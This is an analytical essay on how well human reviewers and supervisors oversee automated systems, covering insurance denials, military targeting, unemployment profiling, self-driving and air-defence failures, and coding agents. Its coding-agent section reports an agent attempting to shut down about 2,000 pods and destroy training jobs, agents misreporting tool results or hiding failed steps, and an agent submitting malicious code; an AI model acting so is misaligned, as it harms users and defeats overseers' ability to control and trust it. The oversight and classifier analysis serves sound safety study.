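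## How much do people who must approve each decision actually decide?

A caseworker who must approve every refusal letter that software drafts can stop any of them. But if she clicks "approve" on every draft without reading it, the agency sends the same letters it would have sent without her, only later. She is in the loop whether or not she reads them. Whether her approval helps claimants depends on how often she stops a letter the software got wrong, and how rarely she stops one it got right.

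### Two measures and their limits

Organisations seldom publish those figures, so outsiders mostly rely on two substitutes: *time per case*, the average time a reviewer spends on each output, and the *override rate*, the share she changes or rejects.

A very short time per case can show that a reviewer can't have done the job, since nobody can read a medical file in a second. A long time shows much less, because the reviewer may have spent it waiting for a page to load or studying the wrong document. Averages can also mislead. If a reviewer studies one case carefully for ten minutes and approves 599 others in a single click, the average of about one second per case hides the careful review.

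The override rate is harder to interpret because it mixes three quantities. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she changes by mistake. Then

override rate = *e*·*h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*.

The table shows three invented agencies, each with 1,000 outputs and an override rate of 1%. In this example, a reviewer who changes a wrong output always replaces it with the correct one.

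| | Errors by the software | Errors the reviewer corrects | Correct outputs she spoils | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency B | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Agency C | 100 | 1 | 9 | 108 |

Agency A has good software and a perfect reviewer. Agency B's reviewer misses nine errors in ten, and agency C would do better without a reviewer. A low override rate may therefore mean that the system is good or that the reviewer is inattentive. A high rate may mean that the reviewer is alert, the software is poor, or the reviewer distrusts the software without reason.

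An agency can tell these apart only if it knows which outputs were wrong. It could have a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the software's answer, or add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewer finds. Both methods cost money, and the results may embarrass the agency.

### Cigna's claim reviews

The best-known figure for time per case comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal company documents, including a spreadsheet of how many cases each doctor had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these cases were denials.

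Cigna's PxDx process, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes don't match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the medical director is a human in the loop by the working definition. One former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit", and reported that 50 claims took about ten seconds.

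At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, according to a ProPublica report reposted by PNHP, a physicians' group. In a prior authorization, the insurer decides on a treatment before the patient has it. A former colleague recalled that even four minutes was too short for some of the company's medical directors. At that pace, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours.

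Cigna objected to nearly all of this. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was simple software that sped up payments to doctors, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". On a page of what it calls key facts, Cigna adds that it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the patient has already had the treatment, and that the software automatically approves 94% of the claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, or appeal.

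These points help in judging how much harm the process did, but are much less useful for judging the reviewers. The software paid the 94% without a doctor, so any decisions by doctors were about the other 6%. Cigna says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that these claims were not reviewed by "a doc or nurse or anything like that". Neither Cigna nor ProPublica has said what share of the mismatched claims a doctor decided to pay.

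Muney defended the arrangement on grounds of cost. Cigna had previously paid many such bills because checking them by hand would have cost more than the bills. If a plan covers a vitamin D test only for certain diagnoses, and the doctor's form lists none of them, a quick refusal may be correct under the plan's terms. But the decision then follows from a rule, and the medical director's signature wrongly suggests that someone exercised judgement.

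Reading the file could have changed Cigna's decision in the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although the test had found one. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer looked at his records and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

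Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals can't show how many of the other denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee wrote to Cigna about its Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run plans mainly for older people. She wrote that patients in these plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorization and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded. She suggested that the PxDx figures might be similar. They might be, but these are different decisions, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

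Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used PxDx. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", finding that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. The judge also wrote that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds per request allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm.

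The court has not found that the reviews took 1.2 seconds, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. This court did find that PxDx had not processed the claims of three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the 1.2-second figure and again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

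By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled the case for trial in November 2027. On 30 October 2026, patients in what appears to be the same case asked a federal court in California to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. A trial might establish what the doctors saw and how often they disagreed with the software.

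### Israeli target approvals with Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a military system called Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His account, published by +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers. An officer had to authorize each strike. But early in the war, according to passages quoted in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking the underlying intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target.

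What a person checks matters more than whether the check takes 20 seconds or 1.2. An officer whom Common Dreams identifies as B. said that "at some point we relied on the automatic system" and checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from a voice.

The officers reportedly knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) explained that it might mark someone who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a militant's phone number. A wrongly marked man would pass the check. An officer could have listened for an hour without finding the mistake, because the speaker's sex doesn't show whether he belongs to an armed group.

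Nover reports in *Israel's lethal AI*, citing The Guardian, that the program identified 37,000 people as potential targets. A 10% error rate across that list would mean 3,700 people were wrongly marked. We cannot infer from this how many of them the army attacked, because being on the list did not necessarily mean being bombed, and the error rate may have varied.

The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed, but said that the system's data was only advisory and that humans made the key decisions. This is compatible with the officers' account, in which a person authorized each strike. The military also said that its rules required analysts to examine targets independently. This conflicts with what the officers described, although the rules may have existed without being followed.

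The evidence is weaker than in the Cigna case because it comes from interviews rather than records. The Conversation notes that The Guardian's report used the same six sources, so it is not independent confirmation. The 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of his own routine early in the war. More than two years later, the military does not appear to have published figures for how long officers spent on targets or how many they rejected.

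### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

An actual override rate is available from Poland, where labour offices used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software calculated how far the person was from finding work and how ready they were to take it. The profile determined which kinds of help the office could offer, and people in the third profile could get very little.

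Clerks could change a profile if it seemed wrong, and they did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry data collected by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The government had presented profiling as a way to tailor help to each person and spend limited money better. It could have argued that clerks rarely changed profiles because they were usually right.

The override rate alone can't rule that out. But Panoptykon's researchers also looked at conditions in the offices, where clerks had little time to consider a result, some feared trouble with their superiors if they changed it, and some trusted the computer to be more objective than they were. Any of these could lead a clerk to leave a wrong profile unchanged.

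The rate may also understate the clerks' influence. A clerk who disagreed with a profile could sometimes get a different one by rephrasing a question or adjusting an answer before the software calculated the result. Records that count only changes to the final output would not show this as an override.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, had to set out what data the offices collected for profiling. The government abandoned the system the following year. The Tribunal ruled on the legal basis for the data, so it did not decide whether a clerk who changes one profile in 170 is exercising control.

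### Where errors get past a reviewer

A reviewer has to do several things in succession to stop an error. She has to examine the case, notice that it is wrong and then act on what she has noticed. Suppose the agency's 400 draft refusals include 50 errors. The caseworker properly examines half of the drafts, notices 60% of the errors in those and acts on 80% of the errors she notices. The number she stops is

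50 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 12.

The other 38 claimants receive a wrongful refusal that a human has approved. The percentages are invented, but because they multiply, a reviewer who is fairly good at each step can still stop fewer than a quarter of the errors. If she overrides no correct letters, her override rate is 12 out of 400, or 3%, which on its own might look like evidence that the software is accurate.

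If she had time to examine every draft and kept noticing errors at the same rate, she would stop 24 errors instead of 12. If better information raised the share she notices from 60% to 90%, she would stop 18. If she acted on every error she noticed, she would stop 15. The calculation assumes that errors are as common in the drafts she examines as in the others. If she skips the complicated ones because she is short of time, she may stop fewer than 12.

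According to critics, Cigna's doctors decided almost nothing because they didn't open the files. The Israeli officers looked at each target, but their check could not expose most mistakes. Some of the Polish clerks may have noticed errors but hesitated to act on them.

The American company naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, is a more extreme example of pressure on that last step. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient should need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports, citing internal documents, that in 2023 the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the software's projection and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide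 and does not make coverage decisions, but employees who risk discipline for departing from its projections have little freedom to do so.

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed, and that only 0.2% appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 90% describes only those 20 cases, since nobody reviewed the other 9,980 again, but many people have repeated it as the software's error rate.

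### What happens in experiments

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the right answers. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT pooled the results of 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever did better alone.

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians would usually call small. People still did better with AI than without it. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, such as classifying an image or choosing a diagnosis. Results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, but these made up only about a tenth of the comparisons.

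The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI did better alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. People who used the AI's advice were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone. When the task was to recognize birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who know the subject can more easily tell when to follow the AI's advice.

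The meta-analysis suggests that adding a reviewer becomes less useful, on average, as the software overtakes her. Wilson and colleagues go further and conclude from it that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which the results don't show. If an AI improves from 73% to 90% and the combination of person and AI improves from 69% to 80%, the combination falls ten percentage points short of the AI alone instead of four, but the outcomes are still better than before. The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI systems have overtaken people at many more tasks since then.

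An agency may, however, want a reviewer for reasons other than average accuracy. It might accept slightly more small errors if its caseworker could reliably catch the rare disastrous one. Most of the experiments gave every error the same weight, so they don't show whether a caseworker could do this.

### Automation bias

One explanation for the losses is automation bias, which researchers divide into two forms. A reviewer commits an error of *commission* when she follows a wrong recommendation despite having contrary evidence, and an error of *omission* when she misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The caseworker risks the first when the software drafts a refusal that the file contradicts, and the second when it doesn't flag a missing document.

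A related effect is anchoring, in which people who see a suggestion before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on both effects and describe studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A language model can produce fluent writing and citations even when its answer is wrong. Reviewers need some shortcuts, because checking everything would take as long as doing the work themselves, but these shortcuts fail on the wrong answers that reviewers are there to catch.

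In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects people from bad AI advice. They recruited 44 doctors who had all taken a course of about 20 hours on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases, with advice from a language model available. Half of the doctors had sound advice and scored about 85%. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases, and those doctors scored about 73%. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors were qualified and had more AI training than most reviewers will get.

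In another 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. The second group was more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A company that lets reviewers approve with one click but makes them write a paragraph to reject may therefore be lowering its override rate. Participants in the experiment who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who were enthusiastic about it.

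Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania published a larger set of experiments in 2026, with 1,372 people. Participants solved reasoning puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Rewards and feedback on each answer reduced the effect but did not remove it.

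On those figures, people would gain on average from a chatbot that was right more than three times in eight. This helps explain why reviewers come to trust such systems, and why an organisation might be satisfied with the results. But the participants did worse on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong than they would have without it, and a reviewer's job is to catch those cases. The participants were answering questions for themselves rather than approving decisions about others, so the size of the effect may differ at an agency.

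One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. This reduces anchoring, but it removes most of the saving that led the organisation to buy the software. The organisation could instead do this for only a random sample of cases, which would also let it estimate the error rate.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor reviews can make the software worse. Developers often train models on human feedback, so wrongly approving an output may later teach the model that it was good. This part of their position paper describes a possible effect more than a measured one. They also worry that people who use coding agents stop paying attention after approving one prompt after another.

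### Green's argument against relying on oversight rules

In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, used earlier evidence of this kind to assess 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm, and some required the human's part to be "meaningful". He argued that they all rested on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted by Wilson and colleagues).

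Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. He also argues that the policies do harm by making it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm. An official who worries that a risk score is inaccurate or unfair can be told that a person will check it. If a decision based on the score then harms someone, the agency can blame the person who approved it, even though that person had little chance of catching the error. Green called this a loophole that lets agencies "shirk accountability".

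He proposed to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. For the refusal letters, the agency might have to plant errors in some of the drafts and show that caseworkers who have a minute per letter can find them. If they can't, the agency would have to give them more time, improve the software or drop the plan.

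A defender of oversight rules could reply that imperfect review is better than none. Catching 12 of 50 errors is a poor result for the agency, but it still helps 12 claimants, and removing the requirement would not make the software more accurate. Claimants may also value having a named official they can call to dispute a decision, even if she rarely changes it.

Green would answer that the comparison is wrong, because the agency might never have adopted the software without the promise of a human reviewer. This is difficult to test, since nobody can observe the systems that governments would have rejected. The first part of his argument has better support, but the meta-analysis found that combining people and AI did improve decisions where the people were better than the AI to begin with. This is a reason to test each arrangement separately, as Green proposes, rather than assume that review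 always fails.

### Reviewers who said no

Reviewers sometimes stop a serious error. In a British test in 2026, an AI agent submitted malicious code to an open-source software project, and the maintainer, who decides which contributions the project accepts, rejected it. Maintainers are usually well placed to do this because they can leave a contribution waiting for weeks, they can read the code itself instead of relying on the contributor's description, and nobody expects them to accept everything.

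Stanislav Petrov had much less time. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computer indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. His job was to pass such warnings to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warnings.

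Petrov had information the computer had not given him. Other operators had seen no missiles. He knew the system was new and did not fully trust it, and he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles. He was an engineer who knew how the equipment worked, so he could judge its output in a way that someone trained only to read the screen could not.

His authority was less clear. He could not have launched anything, and the protocol required him to rely on the computer's readings. He could depart from it because his superiors were waiting for his report, but this was risky, and they later reprimanded him for failing to keep the log properly. He said afterwards that he had thought the chance of a real attack was about even. If the attack had been real, the Soviet leadership would have lost most of its time to respond because of his report.

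## How often can people who only supervise step in in time?

If refusal letters go out at five o'clock unless the caseworker stops them, and the software drafts a wrongful refusal at ten to five, she has ten minutes to notice the draft, see what is wrong with it, decide to hold it and click the button. She will miss it if she spends those ten minutes on other drafts.

### The time condition

Everyone who supervises a system that acts by default has some version of this deadline. Let *T* be the time from the first sign of trouble to an effect that nobody can undo. The supervisor can prevent the effect only if

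time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < *T*.

The time to act includes the machine's response, such as the seconds a car needs to stop. Network delays leave a remote supervisor less time, as Carnegie Council authors point out. The time to notice is the hardest to predict, because an alert person may need half a second and someone looking elsewhere may not notice at all.

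A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows how the condition works in practice. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A computer was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

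| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Approaches at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
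| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the steering wheel |

An attentive driver would probably have seen the pedestrian once the car left the curve. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time. A driver who saw the pedestrian earlier would have had longer, so the investigators estimated that 2 to 4 seconds were available to notice her and start responding. They concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator looked up about one second before the collision, too late to avoid it.

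The alert came much too late to help the operator. Uber had designed the computer to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During that second, the operator was supposed to recognize the danger by herself and take over.

The computer could have reacted sooner than any person. When it registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was a little over 70 feet from the pedestrian. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet, so on paper, full braking at that instant would have been just enough. But Uber had limited the computer to 0.71 g, which requires about 88 feet, and had programmed it not to brake hard if it could not prevent the collision altogether. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid possible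 radar interference. The design therefore relied on the operator in the last 1.2 seconds, and she could not have stepped in in time even if the car had warned her immediately.

### Ironies of automation

The operator was not watching, so the time condition had already failed at the first step. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why designers should expect this. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when something goes wrong.

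Taking over requires skill, and operators lose skill when the machine does the work. They also need to know what the system has been doing, which is hard to keep track of when the system needs no help. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Better automation makes the problem worse, because failures become rarer and the operator gets less practice in handling them. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

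The Tempe operator had this kind of job. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. Her car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she spent 34% of that time looking down at the centre console, where her phone was streaming a video. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds. It passed without incident, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later.

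The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", in which people monitor a system poorly because it seldom fails. Streaming a video was also a deliberate breach of Uber's rules, and many people in boring jobs don't do it. But a company that employs many such operators for many hours should expect some of them to stop watching the road.

Inattention is only part of the problem, as an experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed in 1995. Participants did a simulated driving task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, gave them different amounts of help in choosing routes. In one condition they chose by themselves. In the others the program recommended a route, carried out its choice if they consented, carried it out unless they vetoed it, or chose without them. Then the program failed and the participants had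 to manage alone.

People took longer to make decisions after full automation than after working manually. They had picked up the basic facts about as well, but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for the task. The loss was smaller when they had kept some part in the choice. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving information about it. This is the mental sense of "out of the loop", and people in this state take longer to understand a situation. Even a supervisor who is watching the screen may therefore need longer to act than someone who has been doing the work, although she has no extra time to do so.

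### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame, even if she had little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the people inside.

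The Tempe operator does not fit the part about control very well, because she had a steering wheel, a brake and, if she had been watching, probably enough time to use them. Her situation was different from that of an operator who gets an alarm 0.2 seconds before a crash and is then blamed for not preventing it.

Still, Uber had made her failure more likely. Five months earlier it had stopped putting a second operator in each car, so one person had to do both jobs without a colleague who might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the phone. Uber's cameras filmed its operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's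 crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

Criminal responsibility, by contrast, fell on the operator alone. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's idea explains this outcome better than it explains the crash. The operator deserved some blame, but Uber had chosen the arrangement and could have known its risks.

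The threat of prosecution might keep operators from bringing a phone into the car, but it is less likely to prevent the slow loss of attention that Bainbridge described, which affects motivated people too.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that they also shot down one American and one British fighter, killing three airmen. A Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gave the friendly-fire rate as 18% of engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets.

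In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a crew member must give the order to fire. In its automatic mode, the system fires at objects it has classified as threats unless the crew stops it. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. A 2017 essay for the Washington research institute CNAS, by a psychologist who began working with Patriot in the late 1970s, describes Patriot as one of the first American systems to use "lethal autonomy" in combat.

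Crews had little time to act, which was a reason to allow the system so much autonomy. A course presentation from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives total flight times of six to seven minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and three to four for another, and a crew has only the time that remains after detection. In the presentation's comparison of possible mistakes, a missile that got through might kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. On those figures, a crew trying to minimize deaths should fire at an object even if there is only a 1% chance that it is a missile that would kill 1,000 people.

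But the calculation depends on the crew's estimate of that chance, which the crews were in a poor position to make. British investigators found that Patriot had classified the British aircraft, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. That was enough time to press a button, but their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found a similar weakness among Patriot officers generally. For 12 years the Army had trained them mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

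A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a classified report and published a summary. According to SpaceNews, the task force found that the military had given Patriot too much autonomy and that troops should have had a larger part in choosing targets. The task force also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. A crew that sees only its own system's classification has little basis for overruling it in either mode, so switching to semi-automatic would not have been enough without better information and practice in using it.

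### From approval to supervision in coding agents

The task force wanted people to have more say in individual decisions, but companies that make AI coding agents have been giving users less. Coding agents write software and run commands on a computer, and many ask the user's permission before they act. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, long did this by default, so its users were in the loop.

Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests were probably for routine commands, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. But about 62% of users had also, at some point, switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can change or delete almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks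 switched off.

Anthropic then tested how well people review such requests. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

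In "auto mode", a classifier, an AI program that sorts actions into safe and risky, replaces the user as the reviewer of each action. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers had refused six of the commands it allowed, so the classifier and the testers together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. In this test, adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked by about half a percentage point.

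Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. They also knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and an AI model graded the harm. But the experiment alone shows that a dangerous command can easily get past a person who approves requests all day.

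On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same for most Claude apps. Commands now run unless a classifier blocks them or the user interrupts. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

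These users are on the loop, at least for a task that takes several minutes. They may be out of it for a single command, because a computer can delete a folder before anyone has read the command. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 "pods" (groups of programs that run together) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier stopped it. A person watching might have understood the danger only after the jobs were gone.

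### Do experienced users lose control?

People had been moving towards supervision before Anthropic changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared Claude Code users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and its next stop.)

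Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. On this view, effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action.

The Decoder was less impressed by the same figures and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because going from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the rate but still leaves 91% of turns uninterrupted. Beginners can also correct the agent by refusing a request, which the interruption rate does not count, so the rate may rise partly because experienced users lose that opportunity.

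Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others users had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These users seem to be directing the work with some skill, but this is little evidence of whether they would catch a rare, dangerous action.

The length of the agent's turns also matters. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which a user could easily watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is longer than Bainbridge's half-hour. Few people will watch a screen for that long, since one reason to use an agent is to be free to do something else.

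Experienced users probably supervise ordinary work better than beginners, but nobody has shown that they supervise dangerous work better. To find out, a company could insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous action into an automatic session and measure how many users interrupt it before it would have taken effect. Anthropic's August experiment didn't test this, because its participants were approving requests rather than supervising.

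### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues expect users to get worse at overseeing agents with time. They apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and summarize the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate their work look for evidence, question answers and solve problems themselves less often, and they need those habits to judge what the agent does. Someone who learns a job with an agent may never acquire them. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so any such effect would have a lot of time to develop.

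The design of agents adds to the difficulty because an overseer may have to follow the agent's plan, stated reasoning, tool use and messages to other agents, which all appear faster than she can read them. Some of this may also be wrong, since agents can misreport what a tool returned or conceal that a step failed. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by taking shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent would follow its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests.

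The evidence that reviewing wears people down within a session is stronger than the evidence that months of use weaken their judgement. The testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, which supports the first claim. The second relies more on studies of other AI tools and on users' own accounts. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that does not show that a programmer can no longer spot a bad command.

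Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while it is working. In reply to another objection, they agree that better explanations and logs would help but doubt that these are enough, since a tired person may not read them and an explanation can be wrong. Their doubt seems right, though it also counts against relying on the overseer at all.

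They propose changes for the companies that build agents and for the organisations that use them. Builders could:

- set limits on what an agent may do without approval, so that it asks only about decisions that need human judgement;
- let it finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes together;
- stop it before a consequential step and offer several options instead of a single "approve" button;
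- ask the user at such moments what her approval depends on.

Employers could limit how long sessions last, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI so that they keep their skills. They could plant known errors and give a reviewer a break or more training if she misses them. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for how much output they approve, and assign oversight of an agent to someone whose job doesn't benefit from its output.

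Anthropic's figures give some support to asking people to approve larger units of work. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger, but they were at least making choices. The proposals also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, and that tracking how attentively people review is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge their performance.

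### Where supervision works

A supervisor has the best chance of stepping in in time when the process is slow. If the agency held each refusal letter for five working days instead of sending it at five o'clock, the caseworker could be ill on Monday and still stop a wrongful refusal on Thursday. But she would still need time to read the letters, and 400 new drafts arrive each day. A longer wait would help her deal with sudden problems such as illness, but it would not clear a permanent backlog.

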